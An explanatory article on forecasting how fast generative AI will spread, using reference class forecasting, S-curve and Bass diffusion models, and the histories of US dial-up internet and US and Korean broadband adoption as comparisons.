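# Telecom rollouts from dial-up to 5G as a guide to how fast AI will spread

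## How past adoption is used to forecast AI's spread

Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of people or firms over time. Its pace varies widely. Electricity took about four decades to go from almost no US households to 70% of them, and the telephone took closer to six, according to *After the ChatGPT Moment*, a review of adoption data by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. Forecasters now use such records to estimate how soon generative AI (systems that produce text, code, images or other content on request) will reach most homes and workplaces. Many of the records come from telecommunications. Dial-up internet, broadband, mobile networks and smartphones all spread within the past few decades, while statisticians and pollsters counted their users.

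The speed of adoption matters for paid work as well as product planning. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) modelled an economy in which AI makes existing work cheaper to do. In their model, paid hours fall by 4.6% if the whole gain arrives at once. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by about a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years.

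### Reference class forecasting

The method behind these comparisons comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of evidence. Singular information concerns the case itself, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as the usual sales of novels. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is weak, and that this helps explain why plans overrun. A building is finished on time only if materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each setback is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. They proposed asking how long such projects usually take. Later writers call this the outside view and the set of past cases a reference class.

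*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example of Kahneman's. Kahneman was on a team writing a high-school curriculum in Israel, whose members guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months. The team's curriculum expert knew how comparable teams had fared but had not thought to use that history until a colleague asked about it. About 40% of those teams had given up, the expert recalled, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team carried on anyway and finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

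Kahneman and Tversky turned the idea into a procedure. The forecaster picks a class of similar cases, finds the spread of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, judges how predictable such outcomes are, and moves the estimate towards the class average. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and the publisher can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time. That success rate converts to a predictability of 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1), so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

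Forecasters should adjust ranges in a similar way. If a forecaster's predictions correlate with outcomes at 0.4, the range for the new case should be 92% as wide as the range for the whole class. Someone with moderate insight into AI should therefore be almost as unsure about how long its adoption will take as they would be for a technology drawn at random from the class.

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that a procedure like this will hardly ever predict something without precedent, but argued that a fallible forecaster can catch the few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many ordinary ones as exceptional. That is a good answer for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, but less reassuring for someone who has one forecast to make.

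### Which class AI belongs to

Flyvbjerg and the firm Cowi turned the method into a budgeting rule, which the UK Department for Transport adopted in 2004. Planners add a percentage to their estimate based on how far past projects of the same type overran. For even odds of staying within budget, they add 15% for a road scheme and 40% for a rail scheme. The problem is that the budget depends on how a project is classified. The department lists guided buses on wheels under roads and guided buses on tracks under rail, so a £100 million guided-bus scheme needs either £115 million or £140 million, depending on its category.

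Philosophers call this the reference class problem, in which an event fits many classes and its probability can change with the class. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of it affect every major interpretation of probability, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. Forecasters therefore still face the problem when they call a forecast a judgement rather than a statistic. Kahneman and Tversky described its practical side in 1977 with the example of a new book, which can be compared with others by the same author, on the same topic or of the same general type. The widest class gives the best statistics but may include things too different to compare, while the narrowest may have too few cases to cover what happens next. Choosing well "involves both art and science", according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure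 Projects* (2013), and Flyvbjerg conceded that the choice gets harder with new and unfamiliar technologies.

Forecasts of AI's spread vary widely depending on which past technologies it is compared with. Epoch AI fitted a trend to well-known household technologies, mostly consumer electronics, and extended it to 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. The trend implied about 8 years to reach 10% adoption and about 12 to reach 50%. Weekly use of ChatGPT reached 10% of the US population in just under two years. ChatGPT's growth was also very fast for a consumer app, but less unusual: Epoch AI thought that the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads might have reached 100 million downloads or users sooner. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, compared AI with the internet and found that the internet took around five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached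 in two. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) covers 31 technologies in 139 countries. It estimates that the average delay before a technology arrives in a country fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. This delay is different from the adoption times above, since a technology can arrive early and then spread slowly.

Telecom is a natural class for several reasons. Its services are digital, households and firms both bought them, and they improved while they spread. They also depended on complements, meaning the other things a technology needs to be useful, such as devices, applications, skills and reorganised work. The internet, like AI on most accounts, is a general-purpose technology: one that most of the economy uses, that improves over time and that prompts further inventions. The telecom record also runs long enough to include several nearly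 complete rollouts, along with dated predictions that anyone can now check. The objections to the class are serious, however:

- AI runs on digital infrastructure that already exists, as Anthropic points out, so most users need not wait for a new cable or buy a new device.
- Capable enough systems might clear the obstacles to their own deployment, an argument that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets against the decades that earlier general-purpose technologies needed.
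- AI gains abilities as it spreads, which is why *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) replaces a single adoption curve with three successive waves, on the ground that any fixed ceiling would be too low.
- "AI" covers products at very different stages, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts coding assistants, which software developers took up widely within one to four years, with medical systems that often need three to five years more after matching human diagnosticians in research settings.
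- The result depends on the starting date, which for AI could be ChatGPT's release or something earlier.

These objections do not all support the same conclusion about how fast AI will spread. Existing networks shorten the wait for access, but not the time a hospital needs to obtain approval and train its physicians. The argument that AI will remove obstacles to its own adoption is about more capable systems than those covered by most adoption data so far, so the data can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

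Like most such classes, telecom is also flawed because it consists largely of successes. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn warn in *The Bass Model*, a technical note for marketers, that forecasts from past products inherit a "success bias" because few people know how sales of failed products changed over time. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (Vartanova, Selling and colleagues, 2026) lists the same problem among the limits of what the trade calls "guessing by analogy", along with the lack of clear rules for choosing the analogue.

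Vartanova and colleagues tried to forecast adoption without a historical analogue. They predicted ownership of 65 consumer technologies from ratings of qualities such as usefulness and ease of use, testing each technology with a model fitted to the others. Predictions from a technology's age alone missed by 14.4 percentage points on average. Adding people's ratings cut the error to 12.0 points, and using ratings from the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 instead cut it to 7.1, though those ratings may have reflected training data about how the products fared. But the ratings predicted changes in ownership between 2022 and 2025 no better than a forecast of no change. The approach helps predict how far a technology will spread but does not settle how fast, so forecasters still depend on history to estimate speed.

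### The S-curve

Adoption usually follows an S-curve. It starts slowly, speeds up, then slows again as it nears a ceiling, the share of the population at which it levels off. Fink and colleagues trace the modern study of this curve to Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 fitted S-curves to the spread of hybrid corn across the American Midwest, and to Edwin Mansfield, who did similar work in 1961 on twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railroads. Economists explain the shape in two main ways. Adopters may differ, for instance in size or skills, so that the technology becomes worthwhile for some earlier than for others. Or they may learn from one another, so that each new user makes others more likely to adopt.

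The usual formula for the curve is the logistic:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here A(t) is the share of the population that has adopted by time t, K is the ceiling, t₀ is the time when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and r is the growth rate, which sets how steep the curve is. Adoption takes 2 × ln 9 / r years, or about 4.39/r, to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. For a hypothetical technology with r = 0.5, that is 8.8 years. Because the curve is symmetrical, adoption goes from 10% to 50% of the ceiling in half that time, 4.4 years.

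The ceiling, or the share of people who will ever adopt, strongly affects the forecast. If everyone eventually adopts the hypothetical technology, it goes from 10% to 50% of the population in 4.4 years. If only 60% ever will, the same growth rate r gives 6.4 years, because adoption is already slowing as it nears 50%. With a ceiling of 45%, it never reaches 50%.

The other standard formula comes from the marketing scholar Frank Bass, who tested it on eleven consumer durables in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and used it for a long-range forecast of colour television sales. In the Bass model, F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and it grows according to

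dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The second bracket is the fraction of eventual adopters who have not yet adopted, and the first is the rate at which they adopt. The constant part of that rate, p, reflects adoption that doesn't depend on what others do, driven by advertising or people's own needs, for example. The other part, qF, grows with the number of existing users and reflects imitation and word of mouth. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, the remaining people adopt at a rate of 1% a year at launch and 21% a year once half have adopted. If p is zero and a few users already exist, the model becomes a logistic with r equal to q. If p is larger than q, sales peak at launch and then decline, a pattern that Lilien and colleagues associate with blockbuster films.

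The two coefficients govern different parts of the curve. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, the first 10% of eventual adopters take about 4.2 years to arrive, and going from 10% to 50% takes another 4.9 years. If p is a tenth as large, the first 10% take 9.5 years, but going from 10% to 50% takes only 5.4. A slow start is therefore weak evidence that adoption will still be slow after the first 10%.

Both formulas describe past adoption much better than they predict future adoption. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) showed that S-curves fitted to time series tend to forecast poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point, where growth is fastest, to after it. This is because a technology that will eventually reach 30% of the population and one that will reach 90% can follow almost the same exponential path early on, when the data contain very little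 information about the slowdown that will separate them.

Van den Bulte and Lilien measured the errors in Bass model estimates in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*. In conditions typical of marketing, a standard fit can put the adoption ceiling 20% too low and the imitation coefficient, q, 30% too high. The estimated ceiling is often close to the adoption level in the last year of data, so anyone who fits the curve while adoption is still rising is liable to conclude that it is about to level off.

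Before a product launches, there are no adoption data to fit. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) sorts the remaining options into three groups: borrowing p and q from similar products, asking managers for their opinions, and using Bayesian methods, which treat the coefficients as uncertain. Borrowing p and q is a form of reference class forecasting and has the same weakness. The best model also varies within a single industry. In *Diffusion and Forecast of Mobile Service Generations*, Jha and Saha (2018) compared three models on mobile networks in Germany, the UK, France and Italy. The Bass model fit 2G best, while 3G and 4G followed the logistic curve or the Gompertz curve, a lopsided S-curve. The basic Bass model also fixes the maximum number of adopters in advance and assumes that each product spreads independently of others, which isn't true of mobile generations because each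 one takes customers from the last.

### What to count

An adoption curve also depends on whether it measures access, use or intensity. Access means being able to use a technology. For a network, the usual measure is coverage, the share of people who live where the network reaches, whether or not they use it. Use is whether a person uses the technology at all, and intensity is how much of their time or work it takes up. The three can rise years apart, and a headline about "adoption" may refer to any of them.

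Intensity of use causes forecasters the most trouble because it need not follow an S-curve. Fink and colleagues cite earlier work by the economist Diego Comin and co-authors, who found that the logistic curve stops being a good approximation once one counts how heavily each adopter uses a technology. Epoch AI estimates that the number of ChatGPT users rose by a factor of 2.5 to 3 between November 2023 and October 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that the number of tokens, the fragments of text that its systems process, rose 50-fold over roughly the same period. A chart of user numbers would have missed most of that rise, though some of it may have come from longer answers rather than heavier use.

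Adoption figures also count different units. A household counts as an adopter as soon as one member has the technology, so household figures tend to rise sooner and level off higher than figures for individuals. Asymco's *When will smartphones reach saturation in the US* (2012) put the ceiling for smartphones above 80% of individuals but close to 100% of households. Subscriptions can exceed the population, since one person may hold several. Jha and Saha, for example, list 109.5 million 2G subscribers in Germany in 2016, when the country had some 82 million people. Surveys of firms usually give a business where one employee uses the technology the same weight as a business that has rebuilt its work around it. Epoch AI's comparison sets individual users of ChatGPT against households that owned earlier technologies. This mismatch makes AI's spread look somewhat slower than a household count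 would, so it cannot explain why AI looks fast.

### Yardsticks for comparing rollouts

Telecom rollouts can be compared with one another and with AI by measuring the years from commercial launch to 10% adoption and the years from 10% to 50%. Both percentages are shares of the whole population in question, whether people, households or firms, rather than of eventual adopters, because nobody knows the final level of adoption while a technology is still spreading. PhoneArena's *U.S. smartphone adoption is faster than any other major technology shift*, which summarises an analysis in MIT's *Technology Review*, splits the curve in a similar way, into bands of 0–10%, 10–40% and 40–75%.

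Separating the early and later stages of adoption guards against assuming that both have sped up. In Epoch AI's figures, the time a technology needed to reach 70% of US households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000, but the time to reach the first 10% shows no clear decline. The figures therefore support only part of the popular claim that new technologies spread ever faster, which *Chart of the Week* (DeSilver, 2014) repeated from a chart in *The Economist* that used data from the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

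Even the fall to 17 years deserves some caution. Epoch AI's data end in 2005, and it kept only technologies that had reached 70% by then, which excluded the internet. A product launched in 1990 could qualify only by reaching 70% within 15 years, so slower recent technologies were left out. This exaggerates the acceleration, although Epoch AI judged that its selection did not substantially change its conclusions.

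The time one technology took to spread can help forecast another only if the limiting factor is also known. This is the input whose shortage sets the pace of adoption at a given time. If households waited years for broadband because crews had to dig up streets, that wait is a poor guide to software that arrives through the same cable. If firms took years to get value from the internet because they had to retrain staff and reorganise their work, the delay is much more likely to recur with AI. The limiting factor can also change partway through a rollout, for example from coverage to price or from price to skills, so a forecast based on the duration of one stage has to use the limiting factor from that same stage.

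## Dial-up internet, 1993 to 2001

Dial-up internet ran over ordinary telephone calls. A modem dialled an internet service provider, turned the computer's data into sounds and kept the call open until the user disconnected. More than nine in ten US homes already had a telephone, so providers could reach almost everyone without laying a cable. Yet half of US households did not have the internet at home until 2001, eight years after the release of Mosaic, the browser that made the web usable for people without technical training.

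### How long adoption took

The Census Bureau first asked Americans about the internet in October 1997, in a supplement to its monthly household survey. Most of the figures below come from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *A Nation Online* (2002), which combines four rounds of that survey. The 2003 household figures come from Day, Janus and Davis's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States*, and the 2003 figure for workers comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005).

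| | Oct 1997 | Dec 1998 | Aug 2000 | Sept 2001 | Oct 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households with a computer | 36.6% | 42.1% | 51.0% | 56.5% | 62% |
| Households with internet | 18.6% | 26.2% | 41.5% | 50.5% | 55% |
| People aged 3 and over using the internet anywhere | 22.2% | 32.7% | 44.4% | 53.9% | – |
| Workers aged 25 and over using the internet at work | 17.6% | 20.7% | 26.1% | 41.7% | 44.9% |

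The series starts too late to show when adoption passed 10%, but other evidence narrows down the date. The Boulder Community Network's *Access and Use Issues* cites surveys in which only 10 to 12% of households owned a modem around 1994, so home internet use cannot have been higher than that. In 1995 the polling organisation that became the Pew Research Center found that 14% of adults had internet access, including at work and elsewhere. Extrapolating the Census growth rate back from 1997 suggests that household adoption reached 10% around the end of 1995. Household adoption therefore took between five and a half and six years to rise from 10% to 50%. Adoption by individuals took about six years to do the same, reaching 50% in the spring of 2001. Pew's telephone polls showed about half of adults online a year earlier, a difference partly explained by the Census figure including children as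 young as three.

The internet took two to three years to go from launch to 10% if the launch is dated to Mosaic in 1993. It took less than one if the launch is dated to 1995, as Esposito and Zhang do, when the last limits on commercial traffic ended. *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a 1998 Commerce Department report, popularised an even more flattering comparison, in which the internet reached 50 million people four years after opening to the public, while radio took 38 years and television 13. That count left out the two decades in which researchers were already using the network. It also ignored population growth, since 50 million people were about 19% of Americans in 1997 but about 38% in 1940.

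More Americans also had internet access at home than used it. In September 2001, 56.7% lived in a home with an internet connection, but only 43.6% used the internet there.

### What held it back

A household needed a computer to go online, and in 1997 most didn't have one. Newburger (1999) reported in *Computer Use in the United States* that 76% of households with incomes of $75,000 or more owned a computer, compared with 16% of those below $25,000. Computer owners also needed a modem, which only 23% of them had in 1989, according to a Census finding cited in the Boulder survey of the evidence. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) point out in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that households also had to sign a contract with a service provider.

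The shortage of computers was only part of what limited home internet adoption. In 1997 only about half of the homes with a computer had the internet, but by 2001 the share was 88%. Over those four years computer ownership grew by about half, while the connected share of computer-owning homes grew by about three-quarters, so slightly more of the growth in home internet access came from existing computer owners going online than from new owners. Once nearly every home with a computer had a connection, further growth depended on persuading the remaining households to buy a computer.

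Price was one reason computer owners waited. Until the mid-1990s most providers charged by the hour. America Online (AOL), the largest of them, sold a basic plan with five hours a month for $9.95 and charged $2.95 for each further hour, so someone who went online for an hour every evening paid about $84 a month. In December 1996 AOL introduced unlimited use for $19.95. Demand rose so sharply that many subscribers got busy signals for weeks. *Playing Internet Catch-Up*, a 1999 article in *Diverse: Issues In Higher Education*, put AOL's subscribers at 18 million, twice as many as two years earlier.

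The effect of flat pricing on adoption, as opposed to hours online, is hard to measure. The Census series begins ten months after AOL's change, so it has no earlier figures for comparison. Europe provides some evidence against a large effect. Telephone companies there generally charged by the minute for local calls, while most US households faced no such charge. Yet about 58% of Swedes used the internet in early 2001, compared with 47% of Americans six months earlier. Per-minute charges may have shortened people's sessions more than they kept people offline.

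The internet also became more useful as it spread. The web had just passed a million addresses in 1997 and had more than five million two years later, according to *Diverse*. *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* (2005), HispanicAd's summary of Census findings, reports that 12% of adults used e-mail in 1997 and 55% used e-mail or instant messaging in 2003. The share who bought things online rose from 2% to 32% over the same period. Some of that increase reflects the larger number of people online, but online shopping also became more common among internet users. About 22% of adults used the internet in 1997, so roughly one user in eleven shopped online. By 2001, 39% of users did, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

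Many households still saw no reason to join. In 2001 the Census Bureau asked the 49 million households without home internet for their main reason. Some 53% said that they didn't want it and 25% that it was too expensive. The answers varied greatly between groups:

- Where the head of the household was 55 or older, 69% didn't want it and 14% cited cost.
- Among single mothers, 23% didn't want it and 55% cited cost.
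- Among households with incomes of $75,000 or more, 54% didn't want it and 10% cited cost.

A price cut would have helped the single mothers much more than the older households. "Don't want it" is also an ambiguous answer, because people who have never used something may not know whether they would want it. Households where somebody used the internet at work were far more likely to have it at home (77%, against 35% of other households). In relative terms, the gap was wider among households with incomes below $15,000 (57% against 15%). The department inferred that people learned to use the internet at work, where they had technical support, and then started using it at home. That is plausible, but people who used the internet at work also differed from other people in education and interests, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

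### Internet use at work

Researchers now compare generative AI with the record of internet use at work, so errors in that record matter. Esposito and Zhang report that 16% of employed people used the internet at work in 1997, 26% in 2000, and 42% in both 2001 and 2003, and they say all four figures come from the same question. By those figures, use at work rose by more than half in 13 months and then stopped growing.

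The halt comes from mixing age groups. The 42% for 2001 covers workers aged 25 and over, while the 42% for 2003 also includes those aged 16 to 24, who used the internet less at work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, use rose over those two years from 41.4% to 44.9% among workers aged 25 and over, and from 38.3% to 41.7% among all workers. (Its 41.4% is a slight revision of the figure in the table.) The 1997 figure, Newburger's 16.6%, covers a third group, workers aged 18 and over.

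A change in the wording of the question probably explains much of the jump from 26% to 42%. Age can't explain it, because both figures cover workers aged 25 and over. In August 2000, interviewers asked whether each person used the internet outside the home and, if so, whether they used it at work. In September 2001, they asked people who used a computer in their main job what they did with it, and read out a list of activities. One item was "Do you connect to the Internet or use e-mail?" (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2001*, 2002). An office worker who emailed colleagues but didn't think of that as using the internet could have answered no in 2000 and yes in 2001.

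The two agencies that published the 2001 results treated the change differently. The Commerce Department mentioned in a footnote that the wording "differed somewhat" between surveys, but still reported a 54% annual growth rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics left out the earlier surveys, citing "comparability issues".

Three pieces of evidence favour the bureau's caution:

- Growth was slow on both sides of the change. Use at work rose by 5.4 points in the 20 months before August 2000 and by 3.5 points in the 25 months after September 2001, but by 15.6 points in the 13 months between.
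- The largest gain, from about 28% to 49%, was among technical, sales and administrative staff, many of whom had office e-mail.
- Pew's polls show a much smaller rise. PLANSPONSOR's *Net Casts a Broad Web in Workplace* reports Pew's count of people online at work as 43 million in 2000 and about 55 million in early 2002. The Census figure for 2000 implies only about 30 million workers aged 25 and over, well short of Pew's number, but by 2001 the two sources roughly agreed.

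Pew's numbers allow a rough correction. If internet use at work grew at the rate Pew measured, the 42% recorded in September 2001 implies about 36% in August 2000, not 26%. About ten of the sixteen points would then come from the new question and six from new users. This estimate relies on two polls that defined workplace use in their own way, so the split could easily be off by several points. Still, it is fairly clear that, compared with the usual series, the internet reached a third of workers earlier and grew much more slowly around 2001. Even on the broader question, it had not reached half of workers by October 2003.

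### Basic and advanced use by businesses

Counting businesses instead of workers gives a very different result. *Digital Dispersion* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2002) uses a survey by the market research company Harte Hanks of 86,879 US business establishments with 100 or more employees at the end of 2000. An establishment is a single business location, so a large company could appear many times.

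They distinguished "participation", which meant using the internet for basic business needs such as e-mail and browsing, from "enhancement", which meant using internet technology to improve the firm's computing processes and gain a competitive advantage, for instance through electronic commerce. About 89% of establishments had reached participation, but only about 13% had reached enhancement. A forecaster could therefore have concluded that the internet had spread to almost all American businesses by 2000, or to very few, depending on the definition.

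A whole factory counted as participating if a few people in its office used e-mail, so the participation rate could be high while the figures for workers were much lower. The 89% also does not represent all businesses, because the sample left out small establishments, which make up the great majority of US business locations.

The gap between the two rates probably reflects how much each use required a firm to change. E-mail and a browser worked in much the same way at a bank as at a sawmill, and a firm could install them without changing anything else. To take orders online, a firm had to connect its website to its stock records, rewrite its procedures and persuade customers to use the new system. This explanation fits Forman and colleagues' finding that enhancement followed long-standing differences between industries in their use of computers, because firms with experienced programmers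 and existing systems had less left to build. Location itself explained only part of the lag in smaller cities and some rural areas. Much of the lag arose because the industries that used the internet most were concentrated elsewhere.

### Forecasts, traffic and the fibre surplus

Some well-informed people expected the internet to fail. Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet networking standard, predicted in a column in late 1995 that it would collapse under its own traffic during 1996. It did not, and in 1997 he publicly ate a copy of the column.

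Extrapolating from the boom also gave poor forecasts. In its report on the September 2001 survey, the Commerce Department put growth at two million new users a month. At that rate, about 70% of Americans would have been online by October 2003. But the share of households with internet access, which had risen by nine percentage points in the 13 months before September 2001, rose by only four or five in the next 25 months.

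The most expensive mistake was about traffic, the amount of data the network carried. From about 1997, executives at UUNET, an internet carrier owned by the telephone company WorldCom, said that traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is more than twelvefold growth a year. The Commerce Department repeated the claim in *The Emerging Digital Economy*, and it became widespread among investors.

Few outsiders could check how fast internet traffic was growing. The US government's National Science Foundation ran the main long-distance network, or backbone, until 1995 and published its traffic. Private carriers then took over and kept their figures confidential. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at the telephone company AT&T, estimated traffic from the capacity of carriers' links, data from individual networks and the older public statistics. They found that traffic did grow about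 tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, but then went back to roughly doubling each year, as it had in the early 1990s.

Odlyzko estimated that US backbones carried about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996 and between 20,000 and 35,000 at the end of 2000. If traffic had doubled every 100 days, as was popularly claimed, it would have grown by a factor of about 25,000 over those four years, to more than 37 million terabytes a month. The popular claim was therefore too high by a factor of at least a thousand by the end of 2000.

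A simple check could have raised doubts at the time. The number of Americans online was growing by about 20% a year, so twelvefold growth in traffic would have required each user to generate about ten times as much data every year. Most home users had modems with a top speed of 56 kilobits a second, which took well over two minutes to download a megabyte. Users could stay online longer, but not ten times longer year after year. Traffic was actually doubling each year, and most of that growth came from each person using the internet more. With 20% more users, the average user's traffic rose by about two-thirds a year.

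Carriers spent heavily on long-distance optical fibre, which carries data as pulses of light, because they expected demand to fill it. Some spare capacity made sense, because digging a trench cost far more than laying extra strands in it. But several companies built along the same routes at once, and new equipment that sent many colours of light down one strand multiplied the capacity of fibre already in the ground. In 2001 and 2002, analysts estimated that less than 5% of the installed fibre was in use. Prices for long-distance capacity collapsed. Global Crossing, one of the largest builders, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July after disclosing a huge accounting fraud.

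Commentators now cite the episode as a warning about spending on AI data centres. Traffic kept doubling every year through the crash, so the lesson for forecasting is not simply that demand fell short. Investors had assumed that the growth rate of two exceptional years would last, and they had built capacity where it was not the limiting factor. The new fibre ran between cities, while the connection to most homes was still a telephone wire. In 2001, 80% of American internet users connected by dial-up.

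## Home and business broadband, 1998 to 2015

Broadband is an internet connection that stays on and carries data much faster than a dial-up modem. Dial-up worked over existing telephone lines, but a company had to upgrade the line to a home or lay a new one before the household could subscribe to broadband. Adoption therefore depended partly on which streets companies had reached.

Telephone companies mostly used digital subscriber line (DSL) technology, which sends data along existing copper wires at frequencies too high for a voice call. They had to connect each customer's line to new equipment, usually in the local telephone exchange. The signal weakens with distance, and the most common version, ADSL, had a target range of about four kilometres. Cable companies already had wires into many homes but had built them to send television one way. They had to replace amplifiers so that customers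 could send data back, and run optical fibre closer to each neighbourhood. Fibre all the way to the building was faster than either but usually cost the most, because crews had to dig up streets or string new cable along poles.

The cost per home rises as homes get further apart, because a kilometre of cable costs about the same however many homes it passes. Suppose a kilometre costs $30,000. With 100 homes along it, the company spends $300 per home, but with five homes it spends $6,000. If only a third of homes subscribe, the cost per customer is $900 with 100 homes and $18,000 with five. Telecompetitor's *Broadband gap* points out that sparse areas also got slower DSL because their lines were longer.

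### How long adoption took

The share of US adults with broadband at home rose from 1% in March 2000 to 11% in May 2002, 33% in June 2005 and 51% in September 2007, according to Pew Research Center's *Internet, Broadband Fact Sheet*. It peaked at 70% in 2013 and stood at 67% in 2015.

South Korea moved much faster. The cable provider Thrunet launched broadband there in July 1998. Two telephone companies followed with ADSL in 1999, the new entrant Hanaro in April and the incumbent Korea Telecom (KT) in June. The country had just under 100,000 ADSL subscribers at the end of 1999, and Voice&Data reported two million broadband connections of all kinds during 2000. The share of households with broadband rose from 27% in 2000 to 69% in 2002, according to *Building broadband*, a 2010 World Bank report.

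| | Launch | Reached 10% | Reached 50% | Launch to 10% | 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dial-up era (households with internet) | 1993 or 1995 | Late 1995 | 2001 | Under 1 to 3 years | 5½ to 6 years |
| US broadband (adults) | 1996 to 1998 | Spring 2002 | Mid-2007 | 4 to 6 years | About 5 years |
| Korean broadband (households) | July 1998 | 2000 | Late 2001 or 2002 | About 2 years | 1½ to 2½ years |

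The US launch date is a range because cable companies began selling broadband in a few cities in 1996, but DSL became widely available only from about 1998. The Korean dates are uncertain because the 69% figure for the end of 2002 seems to count every subscription, including those of businesses and internet cafés. Korea then had ten million broadband subscriptions and about 14.6 million households, which gives almost exactly that percentage. *Broadband Korea*, a case study for the International Telecommunication Union (Kelly, Gray and Minges, 2003), put the household share at 43% in March 2002. *A Comparative Study of Broadband in Asia* (Aizu) counted close to eight million subscribers in April 2002, or about 55 for every 100 households. Even on the lower count, Korea went from 10% to 50% at least twice as fast as the United States.

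Most Americans who took up broadband were already online. Between 2002 and 2007 the share of adults using the internet rose by 15 percentage points, while the share with home broadband rose by about 40. These customers already had computers and knew what the internet was for, yet broadband took almost as long to go from 10% to 50% as home internet access had. New obstacles had replaced the earlier ones, so adoption was not much faster.

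*Building broadband* divides the Korean market into an early stage in 1998 and 1999, rapid growth from 2000 to 2002 and saturation from 2003. These stages form a steep S-curve, although the report describes Korea as "defying the S-curve".

### Why Korea was fast

Korean homes were cheap to connect. Customers lived an average of 2.2 kilometres from a telephone exchange, and 95% lived within four kilometres, according to Kelly and colleagues. Apartments made up nearly half of the housing stock. DSL companies could put their equipment inside a tower block and reach hundreds of homes at once, and landlords welcomed it because it made their flats more attractive. From 2000 the government also certified buildings with good connections. National urbanisation rates don't reflect this advantage. ITIF, a US technology policy institute, noted that about 80% of people in both South Korea and the United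 States lived in urban areas, but a far larger share of Koreans lived in apartments.

Price also favored broadband in Korea. Most Korean broadband packages cost around $30 a month for unlimited use, while dial-up users paid for every few minutes of a local call. Kelly and colleagues calculated that broadband was cheaper for anyone online more than 30 hours a month, and the average Korean user spent about 40 hours online. Americans already had flat-rate dial-up, so broadband usually cost them more.

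Providers could charge so little partly because equipment prices fell. KT paid $574 for the ADSL equipment on each line in 1999 and $132 in 2001. Competition and the government also drove prices down. "We're pushing carriers to push the service with low fees," an official at the communications ministry told the Taipei Times (2001), which reported that all the providers were suffering. Thrunet and another large provider, Onse, went into receivership in 2003. Investors in those companies therefore paid for some of broadband's rapid spread in Korea, and forecasters should not expect the same speed where providers have to cover their costs.

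In 2002 KT expected Korea to have 11.9 million broadband subscribers by 2003. ITU (2002) published the forecast that October, along with a count of 9.2 million subscribers as of June. Korea ended 2003 with about 11.2 million and reached 11.9 million around the end of 2004. By June 2005 it had passed 12 million, according to an account published by Tudor Rose. KT's forecast was about 6% too high but roughly a year too early, because when adoption nears its ceiling and growth slows, a small error in the level becomes a large error in the date.

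### Making incumbents share their lines

Most homes had one telephone line, and it belonged to a former monopoly. Regulators had to decide whether to make that incumbent rent the line to competitors. Under a policy called local loop unbundling, a competitor rents the copper wire between the exchange and the home at a regulated price, installs its own equipment in the exchange and sells its own broadband. A lighter version lets the competitor resell a connection that the incumbent runs.

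Supporters of unbundling argued that digging a second trench to every house would waste money, so without shared lines most households would face a monopoly or at best a choice between telephone and cable. Some also expected a "ladder of investment", in which entrants would start by renting and build their own networks once they had enough customers. Opponents replied that a company has little reason to spend billions on better lines if it bears the losses when demand is low but must share the gains when it is high. Entrants also have less reason to build when they can rent cheaply. The United States moved away from unbundling in the 2000s while the European Union increasingly adopted it, which gave economists two large examples to compare.

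Their findings on uptake conflict:

- Howell (2002) concluded from early data on rich countries that unbundling had done less for uptake than competition between separate networks.
- Gruber and Koutroumpis (2012), using data from 167 countries, found nearly the reverse. Competition on the incumbent's DSL network sped up adoption, with little evidence that competition between DSL and cable did. Retail competition had about twice the effect of unbundling.
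- Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2014), in *Unbundling the incumbent*, compared local areas within the UK. Entry through unbundling raised uptake in the early years but not once the market had matured, although it continued to improve the quality of service.

Differences in timing and coverage probably explain part of the conflict. Howell's countries included several with extensive cable networks, while many of the 167 had hardly any cable, so competition between networks could not have done much there. Cross-country comparisons may also make sharing look less effective than it was, because governments worried about slow uptake may be more likely to force incumbents to share. The UK study avoids that problem because every area had the same national rules, but its own weakness is that entrants chose where to go. They favoured larger markets and places next to areas they already served, according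 to the researchers' summary for VoxEU. Unbundling therefore did most for places that were already cheap to serve.

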